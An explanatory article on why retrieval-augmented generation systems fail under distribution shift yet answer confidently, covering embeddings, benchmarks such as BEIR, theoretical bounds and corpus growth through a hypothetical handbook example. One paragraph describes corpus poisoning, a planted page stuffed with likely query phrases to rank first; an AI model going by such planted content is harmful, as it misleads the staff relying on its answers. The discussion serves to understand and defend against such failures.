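# Retrieval failure under distribution shift in RAG systems, and why the answers stay confident

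## How a RAG system works and what it assumes about its questions and documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model that first receives documents fetched for the question. A retriever fetches the documents from a collection called the corpus, and the language model, called the generator, writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They started from the problem that a language model's parametric memory, meaning whatever it learned in training and can state without any document, is hard to revise and inspect, whereas anyone can edit a corpus. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 60% of the systems enterprises build around language models use some form of RAG.

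A RAG system performs as it did in testing only while its questions and documents resemble the ones it was tested on. When they no longer do, the retriever can return worse passages, and the generator may keep producing answers that read the same as before.

At a hypothetical company, an assistant uses the company handbook to answer staff questions about leave. The handbook grants 12 weeks of parental leave. The company then buys a foreign firm, and parental leave rises to 16 weeks for everyone.

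### One request from start to finish

A RAG system does much of its work before anyone asks a question. Software first splits the documents into passages, often called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* that systems split long documents because each covers many themes, and in a single numerical summary the dominant themes obscure the details. But a fixed cut can fall in the middle of a sentence or separate a rule from its heading. In the handbook, "this rises to 16 weeks" may end up in one passage and the words "parental leave" in the one before it.

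An embedding model, a neural network separate from the generator, then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 is a common length). The model is trained to place questions closer to the passages that answer them than to other passages, so texts with similar meanings should end up close together. An index stores the embeddings for fast lookup. With millions of passages, the search is usually approximate, which sacrifices a little accuracy for speed.

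When a member of staff asks "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?", the system embeds the question too. Some systems use one embedding model for both sides. Lewis and colleagues used a pair, one for questions and one for passages. The retriever then scores each passage by how closely its embedding points in the same direction as the question's, commonly with the cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

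Here q is the question's embedding, d is the passage's, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1. With embeddings of only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a parental-leave passage at (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while a canteen passage at (4, −3) scores 0. Lewis and colleagues used only the numerator, so longer vectors can also score higher. Either way, the score measures closeness in a learned space. It doesn't directly measure whether a passage is true, how old it is or whom it applies to, and two versions of a policy page that differ by one number are likely to score almost the same.

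Ranking by embeddings is called dense retrieval. BM25, the standard alternative, adds up a score for each word of the question that appears in the passage, giving more weight to words that are rare in the corpus and correcting for passage length. It uses no learned embedding. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* describes the work from the 1970s and 1980s that led to BM25, which many systems now run alongside dense retrieval.

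The retriever sorts the passages by score and keeps the k highest, the top-k. Lewis and colleagues trained with k at 5 or 10. Larger systems often add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the candidates before the top k are selected. As Shah and colleagues point out, no reranker can recover a passage that the initial search missed. The generator receives only the selected passages, and it receives k of them even when the corpus holds nothing relevant, unless the builders have set a minimum score.

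Recall@k, the usual measure of this step, is the share of the relevant passages that reach the top k. Suppose four passages in the handbook bear on parental leave and three of them are among the five highest-ranked. Recall@5 is then 3/4, or 0.75. If the fourth sits at rank 8, recall@10 is 1. The measure counts all relevant passages alike, so a recall of 0.75 is little comfort if the missing passage is the one with the new number in it. (In work on search indexes, recall@k means something else, the share of the true nearest neighbours that an approximate search finds.)

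Finally, the generator receives the question and the top-k passages and writes the answer one token, or word-piece, at a time. Each token depends on the question, the passages and the text so far. The generator does not have to use the passages, and it can also draw on its parametric memory at any point.

### The same system as a formula

Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, writes the whole process as a sum over the contexts, or bundles of passages, that the retriever might return:

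p(answer | question) = Σ p(answer | question, context) × p(context | question)

The retriever computes p(context | question), and the generator computes p(answer | question, context). The original RAG system by Lewis and colleagues used a similar formula, but its generator could write from each retrieved passage separately and weight the results by the retrieval scores.

In a hypothetical example, parental leave is now 16 weeks, but the retriever returns the old page, which says 12 weeks, with probability 0.9 and the new page with probability 0.1. The generator repeats the figure on the page 98% of the time and gives the other figure 1% of the time. The probability of the answer "12 weeks" is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.88, so the system is usually wrong even though the generator almost always repeats the page correctly. In practice, many retrievers return the same passages whenever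 they receive the same question, which reduces the sum to a single term. Asking again then varies only the generated text, which is one reason why repeated agreement is weak evidence that the passages were right.

Retrieval errors distort p(context | question). Unfamiliar phrasing, a corpus crowded with near-duplicates, and a mismatch between index and embedding model all shift probability towards the wrong passages. The generator distorts the other factor, p(answer | question, context), when it misreads a passage, ignores it, or fills a gap from parametric memory. The two kinds of error can compound, because poor retrieval gives the generator kinds of context that nobody tested it on.

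A change in the facts affects neither factor. When parental leave goes from 12 to 16 weeks, the old page still ranks high and the generator still copies it accurately, so every number in the formula stays the same. The correct answer has changed, but the formula has no term for correctness. The fix still has to change p(context | question), either by removing the old page or by ranking the new one above it.

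### What distribution shift means for a retriever

A distribution shift is a difference between the questions, documents or relevance judgements a system was built on and those it encounters in use. A relevance judgement records whether a given document answers a given question. *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) classifies changes over time by which of these three components is affected and by whether entries appear, change or disappear.

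The purchase of the foreign firm changes the questions, the documents, and which documents answer which questions. The new colleagues ask about "baby leave", or write in another language. The firm's handbook, which has its own chapter on leave, joins the corpus. Once the 16-week rule takes effect, the correct answer to the same question is on a different page. Keller and colleagues observe that real changes often affect several components at once. They also point out that the effect is difficult to measure because new questions and documents need fresh relevance judgements before anybody can score them. If the company reruns its old test questions with the old answer key after the purchase, the outdated answer of 12 weeks will still be marked correct.

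Researchers can separate the changes more cleanly than companies can. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) isolates a change in documents by holding the model, the prompt and the retrieval policy fixed while the corpus grows from one slice to seven of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Because a generator can word its answer differently on every run, the study takes two independent responses at each corpus size to distinguish the effect of the corpus from ordinary randomness. Answers could become incompatible with the earlier ones even where average quality barely changed, so an average can hide a good deal of change in what individual users are told.

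In the original RAG paper, Lewis and colleagues tested what happens when only the facts change. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With an index built from 2016 Wikipedia, it named the 2016 office-holder 70% of the time and the 2018 office-holder only 4% of the time. They presented the experiment as good news, because switching to a 2018 index raised accuracy on the 2018 office-holders to 68% without any retraining. But it also shows how inaccurate the system becomes on current facts if the index isn't updated. The generator was BART, which has 400 million parameters and is tiny by present standards, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems.

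Machine learning has standard terms for the same distinction. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the relation between input and correct output stays the same. New questions and new documents are mostly covariate shift. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, as it does with the new leave rule. This is generally harder to adapt to because the new relation is unknown. Shah and colleagues use "universe shift" for changed facts and "semantic shift" for words that change their meaning, such as "corona" in 2020.

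A retriever that was poor from the start is a different problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, call a retriever robust to a shift if its average score on the new test data stays within a tolerance δ of its score on the old:

|R(old data) − R(new data)| ≤ δ

R can be any top-k measure, such as recall@k. By this definition, a retriever with a recall@5 of 0.55 both before and after the purchase is perfectly robust, even though it performs poorly. The shift did harm a retriever that falls from 0.90 to 0.60, though it still finds more than the first. We can't tell which case a low score reflects without a measurement from before the change.

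Deliberate poisoning of the corpus is a separate problem, which Liu and colleagues treat under adversarial robustness. A disgruntled employee might plant a page promising 30 weeks of leave and fill it with phrases from likely questions so that it ranks first. The foreign firm's handbook can mislead the assistant just as badly, but nobody wrote it to do that. Testing on a random sample of questions gives a fair picture of the damage from ordinary change but may miss an attack aimed at a single question.

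### Correct, grounded and confident

People judge an answer by at least three properties that are easy to confuse. An answer is correct if it is true when the question is asked. It is grounded if the passages the generator received support its claims. In the literature, confidence can mean firm wording, agreement among repeated answers, or a high probability for the answer's tokens. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2025) gives a common version of the token measure, in which a claim's uncertainty is −Σ log p(token) over its tokens. Four tokens at 0.95 each give the claim a probability of about 0.81. This is the probability of the wording given the question and the passages, so it can be high even when the claim is false.

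Each property can occur without the other two, as the assistant's possible answers after the change to 16 weeks show.

| Passages received | Answer | Correct | Grounded | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave only | "I'm not sure, possibly 16 weeks." | Yes | No | No |
| Old parental-leave page | "Perhaps 12 weeks, but the page is undated." | No | Yes | No |
| Sick leave only | "You get 20 weeks." | No | No | Yes |
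| Old parental-leave page | "You get 12 weeks." | No | Yes | Yes |

The first RAG experiments already produced correct answers without grounding. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those passages may still have held clues, so parametric memory may not account for the whole figure. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), which used scientific questions, unconstrained frontier models generally scored better on similarity to reference answers. The paper's diagnostics traced this advantage to parametric memory rather than the retrieved text.

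An answer can also be grounded but wrong if its source is bad. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, notes that in settings such as banking, a grounded answer can rest on a stale or unauthorised document. It therefore checks separately whether the citations support the answer and whether the documents were current at the date of the decision. The term "mis-grounded" covers both the outdated answer "You get 12 weeks" and answers whose cited passages never supported them, so an answer can be mis-grounded even when it is grounded in the narrow sense that its citations support it.

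Julka gives an example of a system that is confident but wrong. It was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, a monument at Abydos. The correct answer is Seti I. The retriever favoured Ramesses II, whose temple stands nearby, and the system answered "Ramesses II" in all five attempts, although the retrieved passages contradicted it. Julka calls a wrong answer that is repeated every time a "silent error".

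Even a correct citation does not show that the model used the passage it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a passage that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the passage played no part in producing the answer. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. Such an answer passes any check that compares it with its source, although the model would have given the same answer if the retriever had returned nothing useful.

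## Questions and documents unlike those the retriever was trained on

A dense retriever learns from training examples which texts to place close together. When the questions or documents differ from those examples, the retriever may no longer rank the right passage above others, even though the software is working as designed.

### What contrastive training teaches

Most dense retrievers learn by contrastive training. Each training example consists of a question q, a passage d⁺ that carries a label as relevant, and a passage d⁻ that does not. The model embeds all three and computes a score f for each pairing of question and passage, often the dot product. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *COCO-DR*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

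loss = −log [ exp f(q, d⁺) / (exp f(q, d⁺) + exp f(q, d⁻)) ]

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the labelled passage when it has to choose between the two. Dividing top and bottom by exp f(q, d⁺) shows that only the score gap matters:

loss = log(1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = f(q, d⁺) − f(q, d⁻)

If the two passages score the same, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 at a gap of 2 and to 0.02 at a gap of 4. Each training step changes the model's weights so that the question's embedding moves towards the labelled passage and away from the other one. The steps become smaller as the gap widens, so a pair the model already separates well barely changes the weights.

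The distinctions a model learns therefore depend heavily on where d⁻ comes from. The easiest source is the passages paired with other questions in the same training batch, which are usually about different topics. Developers also use unlabelled passages that BM25 ranks highly, or passages that an earlier version of the model wrongly ranked above the correct one. If the handbook assistant's embedding model had only been trained on leave questions with canteen passages as the wrong answers, it would learn to separate leave from food. Training would not have taught it to separate parental leave from sick leave, or one firm's leave rules from another's, because no training pair contained those distinctions.

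Few companies have labelled pairs of their own, so most use a model that somebody else trained. For years the standard training set was MS MARCO, which has about 530,000 labelled pairs and 8.8 million passages from the Bing search engine. Researchers call a setting zero-shot when the retriever was trained without any labelled examples from the task. Yu and colleagues observe that this is normal for a new search application, except at large commercial services such as web search.

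### How the right passage loses its lead

A new domain can bring new words, a different style of question, or a different idea of what counts as relevant. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) collects 18 English datasets in which all of these differences occur.

TREC-COVID, one of the 18, contains questions about research papers on COVID-19, a disease that did not exist when Microsoft released MS MARCO. Yu and colleagues looked up the nearest MS MARCO question for several of them, and for "how long can the coronavirus live outside the body" they found "how long does hep c live outside body". Some of what the model learned about viruses on surfaces will carry over, but no training pair taught it to rank a coronavirus passage above an otherwise similar one about hepatitis C. Retrieval can also fail when ordinary words have a special local meaning. If a company calls its payroll system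 Harbour, an embedding model may place questions about it near passages on shipping. BM25 at least finds the passages that contain the word, and Shah and colleagues point out that dense retrieval lacks this protection. Wei, Han and Yang, in *Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval*, report that general-purpose embedding models become less effective on company data for this kind of reason. Their remedy is to train the models on BM25's rankings of the private documents.

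Question style varies just as widely. The test questions in MS MARCO average six words, while those in ArguAna, another BEIR dataset, average 193. Relevance also means something different in ArguAna, where each "question" is an argument and the right result is a counterargument. A model trained to match questions with answers learns to give higher scores to passages that agree with the question in subject and content, so a passage that repeats the argument can easily outscore one that rebuts it.

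This example uses invented cosine scores to show the effect on a ranking. Staff at the newly bought firm ask about "baby leave", a phrase the handbook never uses.

| Handbook passage | "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" | "How long is baby leave?" |
|---|---|---|
| Parental leave: how to apply | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| **Parental leave: number of weeks** | **0.82 (rank 2)** | **0.64 (rank 9)** |
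| Sick leave | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Annual leave | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Carer's leave | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Unpaid leave | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Study leave | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Childcare vouchers | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Baby-changing room | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Travel expenses | 0.35 | 0.33 |

With k = 5, the generator receives the right passage for the first question but not for the second. Most of the other passages about leave scored only a few hundredths lower on the second question, because "leave" still matches, and two passages about babies and children scored higher. The right passage went from 0.12 above the sixth-ranked passage, the highest one excluded, to 0.05 below the fifth. BM25 does better when the unfamiliar term also appears in the documents, but it would not necessarily help here, because the right passage shares only the word "leave" with the second question.

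The best score in the example also drops, from 0.84 to 0.73. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, measure this kind of change with a "retrieval-trust weight", the average of exp(−distance²) over the k nearest stored items. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so the weight for the top five falls from about 0.63 to 0.56. They prove that, as the store grows, the weight depends only on how far the question lies from the region the stored items cover, so it does not measure whether the stored answers have become wrong. Their model is deliberately simplified, and they tested it on synthetic data and images of handwritten digits, so their results don't show how large a drop should cause concern in a text system.

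### What BEIR found in 2021

Thakur and colleagues tested ten retrieval systems on the 18 datasets, which cover nine tasks, from fact checking to finding duplicate questions. They scored each system with nDCG@10, which weights relevant results in the first ten more heavily the higher they rank, then divides the total by the total for a perfect ordering. With a single relevant passage, the score is 1/log₂(rank + 1). In the handbook example, the score would be 0.63 if the right passage were at rank 2 and 0.30 if it were at rank 9.

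Selected results show the pattern. ANCE and TAS-B are dense retrievers trained on MS MARCO. DPR is a dense retriever trained on four question-answering datasets, with the same design as the retriever in the original RAG system. The reranker was trained on MS MARCO and reorders the top 100 results from BM25.

| System | MS MARCO | BioASQ (biomedical) | Touché-2020 (arguments) | Quora (duplicate questions) | Average over the 18, relative to BM25 |
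|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | 0.465 | 0.367 | 0.789 | – |
| DPR | 0.177 | 0.127 | 0.131 | 0.248 | −47.7% |
| ANCE | 0.388 | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0.852 | −7.4% |
| TAS-B | 0.408 | 0.383 | 0.162 | 0.835 | −2.8% |
| BM25 with reranker | 0.413 | 0.523 | 0.271 | 0.825 | +11% |

TAS-B scored almost 80% higher than BM25 on MS MARCO, but lower than BM25 on ten of the other 18 datasets. DPR beat BM25 by 0.474 to 0.329 on Natural Questions, which was part of its training data, but did worst overall of the ten systems. So a high score in a retriever's own domain did not reliably predict its score elsewhere.

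Average scores don't show what caused some of the losses. On TREC-COVID, the median length of the documents in TAS-B's top ten was 10 words, compared with 160 for ANCE. Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training loss functions. A preference for short texts may do little harm on MS MARCO, where passages average 56 words. But TREC-COVID contains many papers with a title and no abstract, and a title alone seldom answers a question.

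The comparison was also somewhat unfair to dense retrieval. Annotators cannot judge every document for every question, so they judge those that existing search systems return, and the benchmark counts everything else as irrelevant. Many of those systems matched words. In TREC-COVID, the annotators had not seen 31.8% of TAS-B's top-ten results, compared with 6.4% of BM25's. Thakur and colleagues judged 980 missing question-document pairs without knowing which system had returned them. ANCE's score then rose from 0.654 to 0.735 and BM25's only from 0.656 to 0.668, which moved ANCE from level with BM25 to clearly ahead. TAS-B also gained but stayed well behind both.

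BM25's score can differ between runs of the same benchmark. On ArguAna it scored 0.315 in the original BEIR table and 0.414 in the rerun reported in *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2024). TAS-B scored 0.436 in the rerun, which beats the first figure by 0.121 and the second by only 0.022. Averaged over all 18 datasets, the rerun put BM25 at 0.429 and TAS-B at 0.424. Contriever, a later dense model, reached 0.448, and SPLADE, which learns weights for words instead of dense embeddings, reached 0.477. Kamalloo and colleagues warn against reading much into such averages, since two systems with nearly equal means can differ widely on individual datasets. A company with biomedical documents would care much more about the BioASQ score than the average.

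### Separating a shift in questions from a shift in documents

BEIR changes the questions and the documents together, so its scores alone can't show which change hurt retrieval. Yu and colleagues measured the two changes separately. They compared each dataset's documents with MS MARCO's by word frequency, and its questions by the mix of nine question types. On a scale where 100% means identical, the BEIR datasets averaged 34.6% for documents and 32.4% for questions. The less a dataset resembled MS MARCO on either measure, the further ANCE tended to fall behind BM25.

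They then addressed each shift separately. For the documents, they continued training the underlying language model on the new corpus before training it for retrieval. Two extracts from the same document served as a matching pair and extracts from other documents served as negatives, so this step needed no labels. For the questions, they sorted the MS MARCO questions into 50 clusters and gave more weight to clusters with a high loss and to those where improvement also helped other clusters. They hoped that a model that handles rare kinds of question in its training data would also do better on unseen ones.

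The document remedy improved the average BEIR score by 3.9% and the question remedy by 1.1%. The first remedy could use the actual documents of the new domain, whereas the second had no questions from it, so the difference doesn't show that document shift is three or four times as harmful. A company setting up a RAG system is in the same position, since it always has the documents and often has few real questions. The results are therefore a better guide to what it can repair than to how harmful each shift is.

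Training on the documents did not close the gap with BM25 on every dataset. On BioASQ, it raised the score of the smaller of two models from 0.353 to 0.429, but BM25 still led with 0.465. On Touché-2020, it lowered the smaller model's score from 0.257 to 0.238 and raised the larger one's from 0.249 to 0.263, while BM25 scored 0.367. This training can teach a model the documents' vocabulary, but it doesn't teach the model a new definition of relevance.

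### Larger models and rerankers

Rosa, Bonifacio and colleagues (2022), in *No Parameter Left Behind*, tested several sizes of monoT5, a reranker trained on MS MARCO, to see whether model size matters more on other datasets. Going from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised its MS MARCO score by about 4%, from 0.381 to 0.398, and its average over the 18 other datasets by about 11%, from 0.478 to 0.532. (The MS MARCO figures use a different measure, the average of 1/rank for the first relevant result, so only the percentages are roughly comparable.) MiniLM, a reranker with just 22 million parameters that was trained to imitate larger models, nearly matched the biggest monoT5 on MS MARCO, with 0.390. On financial questions it scored more than 15 points lower, so comparing the two on MS MARCO alone would have hidden the larger model's advantage.

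Rerankers also transferred better than dense retrievers of similar size. GTR, a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters, averaged 0.458 on the same datasets, although both it and monoT5 derive from the language model T5. A dense retriever has to compress each passage into a fixed list of numbers before receiving the question, while a reranker can compare the passage and question word by word. Rosa and colleagues suspect that GTR gained less from extra parameters because its embeddings had 768 numbers at every model size.

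This advantage takes a lot of computation. The largest monoT5 took 14.6 seconds per question to rerank 1,000 passages on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, though with 50 passages it needed only 0.73 seconds and still scored 0.515. However, BM25 beat the 3-billion-parameter reranker on Touché-2020 by 0.442 to 0.300, on ArguAna by 0.530 to 0.380, and narrowly on a set of tweets. The 110-million-parameter version of COCO-DR averaged 0.462, slightly above GTR, which has more than 40 times as many parameters, so suitable training can substitute for a good deal of scale.

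### How far the gap has closed by 2026

On public benchmarks, dense retrieval has overtaken BM25. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) found that the strongest retrievers were dense models built from decoder-only language models, the type behind today's chatbots. NV-Embed-v2, which Nvidia released in 2024, scored highest on BEIR. It also led on LoTTE, a set of questions about less common topics, where dense models had one of their largest leads over word-based methods. The evaluation also found that models that take a written instruction with each question can be extremely sensitive to its wording. A deployed system can therefore also fail if its instruction suited the benchmark but does not suit the company's questions.

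Even a small, fairly old model can do well in a new domain. *Comparing Retrieval Methods for Academic Advisor Discovery* (2026) searched 768 profiles of computer science faculty at nine American universities. The dense model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 outperformed keyword methods tuned for the task, even though it had not been trained on such profiles.

Results in specialised fields are more mixed. *RARE* (2026) found that recent dense models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the Qwen3-Embedding family, beat BM25 in every domain. Their lead was narrower in finance, law and patents, where documents overlap heavily and many passages match a query almost equally well. On patents, *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) found that nDCG@10 was 55–65% lower for queries whose relevant documents all lay outside the domains in the training data. BM25 remained competitive at about 0.14, ahead of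 some neural models such as Stella-1.5B (0.129). The drop was similar in every model, so some of it may be because those queries were harder.

The largest reversal comes from modern Greek. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) tested retrieval in specialist domains, where BM25 scored 0.757, Qwen3-Embedding-8B 0.680 and an Nvidia Nemotron embedding model 0.362. Model size hardly helped. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the 8-billion one, and the 0.6-billion one scored only 0.07 lower. This seems to contradict Rosa and colleagues, but the paper attributes the small effect of size to this particular corpus. On a second Greek test, BM25 still beat the two smaller Qwen models and was statistically indistinguishable from the largest. Adaptation made far more difference than size. On legal documents, an adapted model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.950, against 0.884 for BM25 and 0.526 for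 the unadapted Nemotron model.

Another reason to distrust the public averages is that many of the "unfamiliar" domains are no longer unfamiliar. Several BEIR datasets include training questions, and developers now commonly use them. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) stresses that this usually does not involve the test labels. But the model has still been trained on the same kind of question, often over the same documents, so the score no longer measures transfer to a new domain. Yu and colleagues flagged GTR's result on Natural Questions as an unfair comparison for this reason as early as 2022.

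Actual test data can also leak into training. Recent embedding models often start from language models trained on much of the public web, where the test questions and documents are available. *HAKARI-Bench* raises this possibility but did not check individual models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked language models on 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions together with reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items changed the ranking of the models. These were general benchmarks rather than retrieval sets, so the finding makes leakage of BEIR data plausible but does not prove it. Developers can also overfit a public leaderboard without training on any of its data. As stephantul explains in *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, they can keep adjusting a model and retain whatever raises the score.

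In October 2025, Hugging Face introduced RTEB, a retrieval benchmark that combines public datasets with private ones. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025) reports that it was a response to a common complaint that models do well on public benchmarks but fall short in production. According to *Introducing RTEB*, the maintainers run the private tests themselves. A model that does much better on the public datasets than on the private ones has probably overfitted to the public ones.

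The gap that BEIR exposed in 2021 has therefore closed on average for English public data, but it remains open in some specialised fields and languages. Nobody can say precisely how much of the improvement comes from better generalisation rather than exposure to the tests. A company can avoid this uncertainty by comparing BM25 with its chosen embedding model on a few hundred of its own labelled questions.

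### A mathematical bound on the damage

Theory offers a different kind of assurance. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, prove a lower limit on how many relevant items a retriever will return after the questions have shifted by a limited amount. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance between the old distribution P and the new one Q:

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(P(x) Q(x)))

The distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If 90% of questions to the handbook assistant are about leave and 10% are about pay, a change to 80% and 20% gives a distance of 0.10.

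In their setting the corpus holds N solved examples, and an example is relevant if it has the same correct answer as the question. The answer that is rarest in the corpus has n examples. If the shift is at most ρ, the expected number of relevant examples among the k retrieved is at least

0.9 k × (1 − 1.5 N × V(ρ)^(n/4)), where V(ρ) = m(ρ) × V

V describes the retriever before the shift. In the proof, it is the variance of the score gap between relevant and irrelevant examples, divided by the square of the average gap, so V is small when the gap is large and consistent. The factor m(ρ) is the penalty for the shift. It rises from 1 with no shift to about 2.8 at ρ = 0.1 and 7.4 at ρ = 0.2.

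An invented retriever with an average gap of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has V = 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. If N is 10,000, n is 40 and there is almost no shift, the bound guarantees that at least 90% of the retrieved examples will be relevant. The guarantee falls to 77% at ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0.2 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Retrieval may still work at that point, because the bound covers the worst shift within the given distance and most shifts are milder. If the rarest answer had 400 examples instead of 40, the guarantee at ρ = 0.2 would be 90%.

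That sensitivity to n shows that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The retriever must already be better than chance, with an average contrastive loss below ln 2, and V(ρ) must stay below 1. The questions can shift, but the corpus must stay the same. The rarest answer must have at least five examples in the corpus, so a handbook that states the number of weeks in only one passage doesn't qualify. The proof also multiplies probabilities, which assumes that each relevant example is outscored independently of the others. In practice, an unfamiliar phrase such as "baby leave" is likely to lower the scores of all the relevant passages at once, and then extra copies help much less than the formula implies.

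The bound can explain which retrievers tolerate a shift. V has to be below about 0.35 for any guarantee at ρ = 0.1 and below about 0.14 at ρ = 0.2, so the steadiness of the score gap matters as well as its width. But the bound can't certify a deployed system unless somebody knows ρ, which requires knowing the distribution of users' future questions. It also covers only the average over questions, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a single question. Even when the retriever finds a relevant passage, the answer may be wrong.

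Kang and colleagues tested a companion bound on how bad the generated text will be, using four text-generation datasets and Llama-2-7B. The bound held, rose roughly in line with the Hellinger distance, and remained informative up to a distance of ρ = 0.2. They created the shifts by reweighting existing test items, which can make a rare kind of question common but can't introduce a new one. New kinds of question increase the distance quickly. If 2% of the questions after the purchase are of a kind nobody asked before, the distance is already 0.1, and at 8% it reaches 0.2.

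## More documents and more machine-written documents

A passage can drop out of the results even if nobody has changed the passage, the question or the retriever. The generator receives only the top k, so each new document that ranks highly takes the place of an older one. In the handbook example, the passage with the number of weeks ranked second for "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?", with a score of 0.82. If the foreign firm's handbook adds five passages about its own parental leave and all of them score 0.83 or more, the right passage falls to rank 7, although its own score is still 0.82. (Under BM25 the score can also move slightly, because a word's weight depends on how rare it is in the corpus.)

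### The chance of losing to a rival

Suppose an irrelevant document has probability p of outscoring the right passage. If the documents are independent, all n of them fail to do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of irrelevant documents ranked above the right passage. The same approximation gives the chance that five or more outscore it, which would remove it from the top five. With p at one in a million, the results are:

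| Irrelevant documents | Expected number ahead | Right passage loses first place | Right passage leaves the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | almost never |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 97% |

A retriever that makes one mistake in a million comparisons is excellent in a small corpus, but with ten million documents it almost never ranks the right passage first.

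Real retrievers decline much more slowly than this, mainly because p differs between questions. Suppose p is one in 10,000 for 1% of questions and zero for the rest. The average is still one in a million, but the right document loses first place on at most 1% of questions, however many documents the company adds. Julka measured the same flattening. With a small embedding model and a pool of 10 passages, the right passage came first for 69% of 143 questions, which implies a p of about 0.04. If p were 0.04 for every question, recall@1 would be practically zero in a pool of 2,489 passages, but it was 0.27. Recall@10 fell from 1.00 to 0.55 over the same range, though the 1.00 was guaranteed because the smaller pool held only ten passages.

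Documents also arrive in groups. If one passage from the foreign firm's chapter on leave outscores the right passage, its neighbours probably do too. Suppose rivals always come in groups of five, and either all five outscore the right passage or none do. With a million documents and the same p, the right passage then loses first place 18% of the time instead of 63%. But it also drops out of the top five 18% of the time, instead of 0.4%. Corpus size is therefore a poor measure of the risk. A company can add 100,000 invoices without making retrieval worse for questions about leave, but five pages about another firm's parental leave may be enough to make it fail for one of those questions.

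### Index size and the length of the embedding

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, used this formula to prove that false positives increase with the size of the index. They also proved that p rises as embeddings get shorter. Embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. Around the question, draw a circular cap that just reaches the right passage. Any document inside the cap is closer to the question and outranks it. If documents are spread evenly over the sphere, p is the cap's share of the surface:

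p = area of cap / area of sphere

If the right passage has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the query, a quarter of the surface of a three-dimensional sphere is closer to the query than that passage is. With 128 dimensions, the share is roughly one in a billion.

Dense retrieval would hardly ever fail if real embeddings behaved like this, but they cluster in a narrow part of the space. Reimers and Gurevych therefore measured the effect of index size directly. They trained DistilRoBERTa, a small 2020-era model, on MS MARCO. They started with an index of only the relevant passages for 6,980 questions, then added random passages until it held all 8.8 million. The scores below are the average of 1/rank for the relevant passage, times 100, with no credit below rank 10. The "hard negatives" used in training were wrong passages that a word-based search had ranked highly.

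| Retriever | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.9 | 63.9 | 40.1 | 17.6 |
| Dense, 768 numbers, no hard negatives | 89.0 | 71.1 | 42.2 | 17.3 |
| Dense, 128 numbers, hard negatives | 90.3 | 77.9 | 54.5 | 27.3 |
| Dense, 768 numbers, hard negatives | 91.5 | 79.4 | 56.1 | 28.6 |

The dense model without hard negatives led BM25 by nine points in the index of 10,000 passages but fell just behind it in the full index of 8.8 million, so a test on the small index would have led a company to choose the wrong model for the full one. At full size, hard negatives made far more difference than embedding length, which suggests that better training can offset much of the problem.

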